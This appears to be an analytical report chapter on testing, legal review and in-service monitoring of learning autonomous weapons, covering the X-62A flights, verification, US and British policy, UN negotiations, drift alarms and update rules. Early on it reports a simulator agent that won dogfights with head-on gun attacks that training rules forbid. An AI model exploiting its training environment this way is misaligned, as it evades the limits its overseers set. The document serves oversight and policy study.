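The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developers used reinforcement learning to train AI agents in simulators. The agents began flying the X-62A in December 2022 and flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres an hour.

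Onboard limits could disconnect the learned agents and return control to the safety pilots in the cockpit, who could also take over at any time. The Air Force said that the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Training rules, such as minimum distances between aircraft, also applied. These rules mattered because an agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator contest that DARPA held in 2020, partly by making head-on gun attacks. It had learned these attacks because they won in the simulator, but Air Force training rules forbid them.

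After the first flights, the programme's manager said that the results differed somewhat from the simulations, though without major problems. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights can't serve as a reliability test. Even if all 21 had used the same software and no pilot had taken over, they would have ruled out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight.

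The flights also did not test distinction. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so the agents didn't have to find or recognise their opponent, and they fired no real weapons. The flights showed that a learned controller can fly a fast aircraft close to another one while fixed limits and people guard against its mistakes. According to public accounts, the agents learned before and between the flights, which is closer to a series of updates than to field learning.

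In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, with a safety pilot aboard. The US Air Force's two prototype uncrewed escorts, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. They have no cockpit, so testers must establish beforehand that onboard limits and a remote operator can do what the X-62A's safety pilots did.

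### Testing against an enemy

Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails in expected conditions, while red teams act as the enemy and look for conditions in which it fails badly. A red team for the example munition would drape netting over tractors, paint tank-like shadows on the ground, jam the radio just before a dive and then combine whatever worked. The team should start with the information and equipment a capable enemy might have, including a captured munition, and then try attacks with full access to the model.

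If the test team makes the weapon fail even once, the reviewer knows that it has a weakness and can exclude the conditions that cause the failure or ask for a fix. If the team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how hard it tried, so the report should state how many people worked on the test, for how long and with what access. It also helps if the team doesn't answer to an officer whose programme would be delayed by finding a weakness.

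### Proof and its limits

For some parts of a weapon, engineers can use formal verification, which gives stronger evidence than sampling. They state a required property mathematically and use software to prove that it holds for every permitted input. The timer and boundary logic of the example munition suit this method because they are short programs with clear rules. Engineers could prove that, whatever command the learned controller proposes, the monitor turns the munition back before the edge of the box, as long as the position error stays below 50 metres and the controls respond as specified. The proof would still hold however much the controller learned, because it does not depend on what the controller does. Flight tests would still have to show that the 50-metre assumption is true.

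Neural networks are much harder to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each of the system's networks had 300 simple units that passed on positive inputs and otherwise produced zero. In principle, these units could be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex could rule out most of them without checking each one, but some proofs still took many hours. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem belongs to a class that no known method can solve quickly in every case. Later tools handle far larger networks, but usually by proving something narrower, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture can alter the network's answer.

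The main difficulty is stating what to prove, and faster tools would not remove it. The collision-avoidance networks took a few numbers such as distance, speed and heading, so engineers could define "an aircraft approaching from the left" exactly. Nobody can write a formula that covers every possible picture of a tractor and nothing else. A proof about small pixel changes therefore can't establish that the munition will recognise a tractor from a new angle or under a tarpaulin. The proof also applies only to the parameters the tool examined, so each learning step invalidates it and somebody has to run the tool again.

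### American and British requirements

The US Department of Defense has the most specific published policy. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) studies the 2012 version of the department's Directive 3000.09, which required rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. The paper calls this indirect human control because it depends on how far people can trust the system's performance, not on whether an operator can override it. On this view, testing is part of how people control the weapon, and poor testing reduces their control even if the operator's controls work.

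The 2023 version kept these requirements. Testing must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures, so in effect testers have to imitate an enemy. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system whose operating state changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again to check that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

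Read strictly, that rule would stop the example munition from using anything it learned until testers had examined it, as in the gated design described earlier. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as a change of operating state, and a developer could argue that adjustments within an already tested range don't count. The reviewer should accept this argument only with evidence from learning histories like those described above. The directive sets no error rate or number of trials. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive its senior-level review in cases of urgent military need.

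Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive, so that version was probably still in force at the time. But fewer staff are available to check compliance. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the people buying the weapons. The order cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

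The armed services' own test agencies still carry out operational testing, but the cuts left fewer people outside the services who can question a test plan, at a time when learned software makes such plans harder to judge. A reviewer who receives a favourable report now has more reason to ask who designed the tests and whether anyone independent saw the raw results.

Britain's main policy on defence AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all defence AI, from office software to weapons, and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. It puts into practice principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including reliability, which calls for regular review and testing of performance limits, particularly where systems learn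 over time or go into new settings.

JSP 936 is clearer about who is responsible for the risk than about what the tests must show. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate either. That is sensible because the policy also covers spreadsheets, but it means the British reviewer must set a rate for each weapon. The American directive gives a reviewer a clearer reason to send a weapon back for testing after it has learned something. Neither policy explains how to test a learning process before approval.

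### The UN group's clauses

Two days before the expert group adopted its report, states were still debating a draft paragraph on testing. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted it to mention realistic simulations, and Ukraine said that these must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain doubted that simulations would be necessary in every case, since other tests might establish a weapon's performance. Stop Killer Robots had urged caution about tests based on "realistic simulations". Mexico was also willing to accept a reference to representativeness, an idea it credited to the ICRC. Representativeness is the more useful term for reviewers, because a simulated village can look realistic but lack objects the weapon might encounter in a real one, such as farm machinery.

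The same paragraph required weapons to be predictable. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair had removed the qualifier "adequate" as ambiguous and extended the requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier restored, and Britain proposed "sufficiently". Their objection was reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and states would be tempted to ignore an unqualified requirement. But "sufficiently" sets no standard either until someone specifies an error rate, a set of conditions and a level of confidence.

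Britain also observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use all three. It took traceability to mean being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and wanted the text to refer only to explainability. Dropping traceability would lose something useful for learning weapons, because an engineer who cannot explain why a model classified a tractor as a tank may still be able to trace the error to a change the model learned on a particular flight.

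On 3 September the chair weakened the paragraph slightly, so that states would ensure only that a weapon "can be understood", explaining that an understanding of it is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript. The words "predictable" and "reliable" were then removed in the late deletions described earlier, which Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, dates to the last 15 hours of talks. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja also writes, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that the group failed to agree on "adequately predictable".

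The adopted report, as the chair presented it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". The chair's account didn't mention explainability or simulations. For a weapon that learns, those circumstances include what it has learned. A single average error rate can't show how a weapon's effects differ between circumstances, so a reviewer can cite the requirement when asking for results across the full range of operating conditions.

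Liivoja makes a fair case against relying on predictability as a standard. The term is open-ended, criteria are hard to fix in advance, and armies want to be unpredictable to their enemies. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a commander can know that the munition will attack only tanks inside a defined area while the enemy doesn't know which tank or when. Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should spell out what predictability requires instead of using it as a label. Statistical testing suits this approach well, because a weapon can fail a requirement such as "fewer than one error per 1,000 civilian vehicles, at 95% confidence, in each approved combination of conditions".

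Buyers may struggle to check such a claim. Another United Nations transcript shows that, just before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that nothing in it requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A buyer who wants access to these has to negotiate it. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a SIPRI briefing that identified procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and assurance. The contract for a learning munition should let the buyer run its own tests on both the delivered model and the learning algorithm, using pictures the seller has never seen.

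## Monitoring in service and the need for a new review

Tests before approval cover the example munition only as it was when testing ended. If it keeps learning, someone has to monitor it in service and decide when it has changed enough to need another legal review. In 2023, the legal scholar Tim McFarland and the engineer Zena Assaad set out how a series of reviews could keep such a weapon compliant with Article 36.

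### Reviews that look ahead

Article 36 requires the review during a weapon's study, development, acquisition or adoption. McFarland and Assaad argue that, on a plain reading, reviewers must finish before anyone deploys the weapon. For a learning weapon, reviewers would have to anticipate every event that might make it change, predict each change, and be confident that the results would all be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be technically impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

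Many specialists have therefore proposed periodic reviews after deployment. States that conduct reviews generally cover modified weapons too, and McFarland and Assaad see no reason why a person has to make the modification. But a periodic review may come after the weapon has already fought in a way that nobody reviewed. To prevent this, they say that every review, including the first, must cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next one. In set notation, which they don't use themselves, the condition is:

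B(t) ∪ R(t, t + Δ) ⊆ L

Here B(t) is what the weapon does now, R is what it could learn to do in the interval Δ before the next review, and L is what the law permits. If reviewers are sufficiently certain at each review that this condition holds, the reviews together satisfy Article 36.

The review schedule therefore has to match the pace of learning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer will accept an error rate of up to 0.2% on civilian vehicles and the example munition's rate is now 0.1%. In the worst learning history that testers ran, the rate rose by 0.01 percentage points every ten missions. At that rate, the munition could learn from 100 missions before reaching the limit. If the unit flies 30 missions during a review, the next review has to start after 70 missions.

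Counting missions makes more sense than counting weeks, because a unit may fly five one week and fifty the next. The munition should stop learning when its allowance of missions runs out. McFarland and Assaad ask whether reviewers can reliably reach weapons in a combat zone, and whether enough experts will be available there. With an automatic stop, the army loses some adaptation if a review is late, but it isn't left using an unreviewed weapon.

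The calculation assumes that performance worsens steadily, but Nguyen and colleagues' thermal detector failed on large drones almost at once. If a weapon could deteriorate that fast, no interval would be both short enough to be safe and long enough to complete a review, so the reviewer should not allow the weapon to learn.

### When learning calls for a new review

McFarland and Assaad distinguish optimisation from modification. A weapon optimises when it gets better at a fixed task without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. It must not learn to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the type of risk, is modification and needs a new review, because the state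 must reconsider whether it is still taking all feasible precautions in its choice of means and methods.

Risk is a better test than the amount of software that changed, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the example munition used to miss half the moving vehicles it dived at, including tractors it had mistaken for tanks, but learns to aim ahead and now hits nearly all of them. It will destroy almost twice as many moving tractors, although it misidentifies no more of them than before. Learning to aim ahead, McFarland and Assaad's own illustration of optimisation, could therefore need a new review.

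A change can also reduce the total risk while creating a new type of risk. If the munition stops attacking twenty kinds of tractor but starts attacking one kind of ambulance, the type of risk has changed, so the test correctly requires a review. A developer who reports only the total number of errors would hide the reason for the review.

Learning to recognise disguised tanks is the most awkward case. The task is still to attack tanks, so the change looks like optimisation. Whether it is depends on whether the weapon now mistakes tractors for tanks more often, and testers must do much of the work of a review to find out. Reviewers can therefore presume that any change to what the weapon recognises as a target is a modification until tests show that the risk has not gone up.

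Sometimes the risk rises although the weapon has learned nothing, as when villagers return to an area that the reviewer assumed was empty. McFarland and Assaad's distinction concerns learning, so it doesn't cover this. A reviewer could set these triggers in the approval:

- a change to target recognition that tests have not yet cleared;
- a new type of target, sensor, warhead or learning algorithm;
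- planned use outside the tested conditions;
- a drift alarm that engineers can't explain;
- a wrongful attack that investigators trace to something the weapon learned;
- the end of the learning allowance.

The December 2025 draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems included a clause calling for a review of modifications with "a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on the weapon's anticipated effects. The clause didn't specify who or what makes the modification, so it could cover changes a weapon makes to itself. The reference to effects would also cover a munition that gets better at hitting moving tractors. But the clause didn't expressly require the review before the modified weapon is used, and it said only that states "should" ensure a review. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement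 to the group in March, called for negotiations to turn the text into a binding instrument.

The revised draft of 3 September still included legal reviews, and Armenia welcomed this, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair said the draft used "material" throughout, so the word probably replaced "significant" in the text on legal reviews too.

A weapon may also change even if each of its parts stays the same. Sari points out in EJIL:Talk! that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination that finds and attacks a target can vary with the circumstances. If the example munition starts taking cues from a different reconnaissance drone, it may make different errors even though its own model has not changed, so a reviewer should treat a new data feed like a new sensor.

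### Whether later reviews come too late

States agreed to review weapons in order to prevent unlawful harm. A review in June comes too late to prevent the munition from attacking a family's tractor in May. W. Hays Parks, a US government lawyer who wrote on weapons reviews, described the duty as prospective, and McFarland and Assaad accept that reviewing behaviour only after the weapon has used it would defeat the purpose. They respond that the April review must already have covered anything the munition could learn by May.

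This answers the legal objection, although a later review still can't make up for an inadequate earlier one. The answer also depends on a forecast of what the weapon might learn. Monitoring in service is meant to catch wrong forecasts, but sometimes it does so only after somebody has died. In 2021, Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi were more hopeful that continuous checks during operations would keep unpredictable behaviour from leading to violations. Such checks can stop a munition before it crosses a boundary, but if they detect a misidentified tractor at all, it will usually be after the attack.

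Sara Bazoobandi goes further in a paper for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026). Bazoobandi accepts that reviewers can assess a weapon whose training ends before deployment. But a weapon that learns during operations may develop unlawful behaviour without its operators noticing. Bazoobandi concludes that reviewing such a weapon in advance is meaningless, that states fielding one can't show compliance with Article 36, and that a treaty should ban such weapons.

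Advance review can still be meaningful for weapons whose learning has firm limits. With a learned veto or a proven run-time monitor, some limits hold whatever the munition learns, so reviewers can assess them beforehand. Where a reviewer can't establish such limits, the review can still end in a refusal, which is meaningful as long as the government respects it.

The two sides nearly agree, though, about free learning in target recognition. McFarland and Assaad doubt that anyone could predict such learning well enough, and Bazoobandi's case rests mostly on the same point. They still disagree about the remedy. A treaty ban on all learning during operations would be simpler to write, but it would also prohibit learned vetoes and navigation, which reviewers can assess.

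### Why combat hides errors

Monitoring starts with a log of each flight. The unit needs it to record the model version, the munition's position, the images and scores used for each decision, and every intervention by the monitor or an operator. The munition has to transmit this data before it strikes. Jamming will leave gaps, probably where the fighting is heaviest, so the surviving logs will not be a representative sample of all flights.

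Even complete logs record only how the munition classified an object, so investigators still have to find out what the object was. Suppose they identify the wreck in 40 of 100 strikes, and find 38 tanks and two tractors. If the other 60 strikes were similar, 5% of all strikes hit civilian vehicles. But if investigators know nothing about those 60, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. The 60 probably weren't similar, because investigators can mainly reach wrecks on ground their own side holds.

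The facts about a strike can take weeks to emerge, even when people choose the target. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people had watched the targeted car for hours. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had investigated.

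Official records may also miss most of the harm. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on visits to the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A drift alarm that relied on records this incomplete would almost never go off.

### Drift alarms

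Engineers can watch for some kinds of drift without knowing what each object was. They can track the contrast of the pictures, the spread of confidence scores and the share of vehicles that the munition identifies as tanks. If that share rises from 3% to 9% in a week, more tanks may have arrived, or the model may have started to mistake tractors for tanks. A person has to look at the pictures to find out which. The share may also stay the same, and trigger no alarm, if the model starts to mistake tractors for tanks while missing an equal number of real tanks.

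An alarm based on known answers is more informative. Suppose that every week reconnaissance aircraft film 5,000 different civilian vehicles, people confirm what they are, and engineers run the pictures through the munition's current model on the ground. (All the figures in this example are invented.) At the approved error rate of 0.1%, they should see about five mistakes a week. If the rate doubles, they should see about ten. Chance makes both numbers vary, so the engineers have to choose a threshold:

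| Mistakes in a week that set off the alarm | False alarms while the rate stays at 0.1% | Average time to an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | About one every 7 or 8 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 12 or more | About one every 3½ years | 3.3 weeks |

If the unit flies 100 missions a week with 15 civilian vehicles in each box, a doubled error rate adds about 1.5 wrongful attacks a week. The higher threshold delays the alarm by two weeks on average, allowing about three more wrongful attacks. A false alarm might ground the munition for a day while people check, so the lower threshold is easily worth the extra false alarms.

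That changes if every munition learns separately. With 100 different models to test each week, the lower threshold would produce about 13 false alarms a week, and the staff might well start ignoring them. This is another practical reason to keep the whole fleet on one version.

Engineers can shorten the delay by adding up evidence over several weeks. In a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, known as CUSUM, they keep a running total:

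S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

Here x is the number of mistakes this week and k is an allowance for ordinary mistakes. If k = 7 and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 6, three weeks with 9, 10 and 9 mistakes give totals of 2, 5 and 7. The alarm goes off in the third week, although no single week reached 12 mistakes. As before, raising the limit on the total means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

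Getting 5,000 confirmed pictures a week would be hard in a war. The pictures also have to resemble those from the munition's own sensor, and pictures taken from an aircraft at high altitude show vehicles from a steeper angle. A reviewer who makes approval conditional on a drift alarm should ask where its pictures will come from, and what the unit must do in a week when there are none.

### Regression tests, rollback and fleet records

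A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Testers should compare the old and new models picture by picture, because the average alone can be misleading. Suppose the old model misidentifies ten civilian vehicles in a set of 10,000 and the new one misidentifies eight. If six of those eight are buses that the old model recognised, the new model is more dangerous. Testers should also add pictures from every incident to the test set and withhold some of them from the developers.

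Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, can increase the damage from a fault. The American trading firm Knight Capital had installed new software on seven of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software reactivated old code on the eighth server, which began sending unwanted orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

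To avoid both of Knight's mistakes, a unit with the example munition needs a register of every munition's serial number, model version and approval, and a launch station that blocks any munition whose software doesn't match. It also has to rehearse the rollback, which must restore a compatible set of model, monitor and operator software. The register should show which data each version learned from. Otherwise the unit can't tell how far back to go, and its next retraining may bring back the same error from the same pictures. Munitions already in the air will usually have to abort and fly home.

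Returning to a version that lawyers have already approved shouldn't need another review if the conditions they assumed still hold. The army may miss some targets, though, because the older model won't recognise the latest disguise.

If each munition learns separately, a fleet of 1,000 could need 1,000 approvals. McFarland and Assaad ask how a state could review each one, and mention research into systems that would report their own learning and flag when a review might be due. Self-reporting can show that a model has changed, but not that it now mistakes tractors for tanks, because the model has no other classification to compare with its own.

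Incident reports fill some of this gap. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS included a requirement for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Units should also report near misses, such as when an operator vetoes an attack on a bus, because these will be more common than confirmed wrongful attacks. Reports from residents, journalists and aid workers should go to the same investigators.

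One wrongful attack doesn't prove drift. At the hypothetical rate of 0.015 per flight used earlier, an army should expect one in about every 67 flights even if nothing has changed. Two in ten flights would happen only about 1% of the time at that rate, so they would be a good reason to ground the version at once. Every suspected violation still needs an investigation, whether or not the error rate has changed.

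### Tyres on tanks

The example of tyre-covered tanks from the May 2025 symposium is a useful test case. In the Lieber Institute's account, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough of the US Army ask when an update to counter such a disguise needs a new legal review if the army wants the update within hours.

Russia used a similar trick in 2023, when it laid tyres on parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

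Suppose the example munition has a frozen model, and several of these munitions have flown home from a column that a reconnaissance drone filmed. Analysts find tyre-covered tanks in the footage and label the pictures, and engineers retrain the model. The figures here are invented. The old version found 20% of the tyre-covered tanks, and the new one finds 85%. The new version's error rate on the usual civilian pictures is still 0.1%.

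The usual pictures include hardly any civilian vehicles loaded with tyres, such as scrap lorries and farm trailers. The model is now more likely to misidentify these than any other objects. By evening the testers have found 300 pictures, each of a different vehicle of this kind, and the new version makes no mistakes on them. But 300 trials without a mistake rule out only error rates above about 1%, which is ten times the rate the reviewer approved.

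The reviewer can still allow the update that day by shrinking the operating envelope. The original approval assumed 15 civilian vehicles in the box, which gave 0.015 expected wrongful attacks per flight. If the new version's error rate might be as high as 1%, keeping the same risk allows only 1.5 vehicles. The unit could therefore use the new version at once in boxes with no more than one civilian vehicle, and return to the larger limit after about 3,000 error-free trials.

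Not every update needs this much attention. A reviewer could sort them in the original approval:

| Route | Updates to the example munition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved | Return to an approved version; retraining on a type of covering listed in the approval | The update passes every test in the approved plan, and the unit notifies the central legal office |
| Local review | Retraining on an unlisted covering, such as tyres, for the same types of tank | A senior lawyer in the theatre and an independent tester both agree; the envelope shrinks until the evidence improves; the central office can suspend the update |
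| Central review | A new type of target; a new sensor or learning algorithm; a larger envelope; any change to the monitor; any update that fails a test | A full functional review before use |

This sorts updates by how they could affect people. Adding "lorry" to the list of targets would go to the central office even if it took only one line of code, while retraining could qualify as pre-approved even if it changed every parameter in the model.

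### Letting field lawyers decide

In the US Army, according to McKee and Colclough, the National Security Law Division at headquarters reviews weapons. Soldiers who substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects invalidate its legal opinion, and the division has to review it again. McKee and Colclough call this central process "a single point of failure" that can't keep up with innovation like that in Ukraine. They make three proposals:

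- Legal advisers in units would conduct preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up as the weapon matures. Approval could move to lower levels during major combat operations.
- Commanders and lawyers at theatre level would decide certain categories of review. Headquarters might review a base system once and let the theatre review its modifications.
- A board at headquarters would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen them.

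They are right that delay is dangerous. If a review takes weeks and the enemy changes its disguise in days, soldiers may install updates without a review. The Army's rule makes this easier to justify, since an officer could say that a munition retrained on tyres still has the same intended use and much the same effects. McKee and Colclough want a stricter definition of a substantial modification, but they do not say when retraining on new enemy tactics would meet it.

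Having theatre lawyers review changes to a base system is the most promising of these ideas, provided that headquarters sets the limits first. A theatre command can give its lawyers engineers and a test set, but a brigade's lawyer will seldom have either and works beside a commander who wants to use the munition quickly. The brigade's lawyer can collect the facts and block a bad update, but shouldn't be the only person to approve changes to target recognition. Different theatres might approve conflicting versions or allow a series of small changes that add up to a large one, so headquarters needs to receive every decision and test result within a day or so.

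A fast-track board would help with updates that have to go to headquarters. AI screening is riskier, because if the software wrongly marks an update as routine, perhaps nobody will look at it again. Wrongly marking one as urgent only wastes an hour of a lawyer's time. The software should therefore be able to move a case up the queue but never to clear it.

None of the proposals makes testing faster. In the tyre example, a lawyer could read the results in an hour, but finding 3,000 pictures of lorries laden with tyres might take weeks unless the army had collected them before the war.

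### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the modified device. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

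FDA guidance from December 2024 explains what such a plan for AI software should contain. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and together. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, including the results that version must achieve. The manufacturer also has to state whether updates will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same one. The FDA wants a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device has to keep its intended use.

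A plan for the example munition could list netting, timber and foliage as coverings that engineers may retrain the model on. It would specify the tests, including tests on covered civilian vehicles and ambulances, and the maximum error rates. The lawyers would do most of their work before the fighting, when they have time to argue about the limits. This fits McFarland and Assaad's condition well, because the first review covers a defined set of later versions.

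Weapons reviewers can't adopt the FDA's system unchanged. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a state reviews its own weapons. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later with a biopsy, and they don't face an opponent trying to deceive the scanner. An enemy who learns that the plan covers netting has a reason to switch to tyres. Such plans therefore work best for changes that reviewers can foresee, and an army will still need lawyers and testers on call for disguises the plan doesn't cover.
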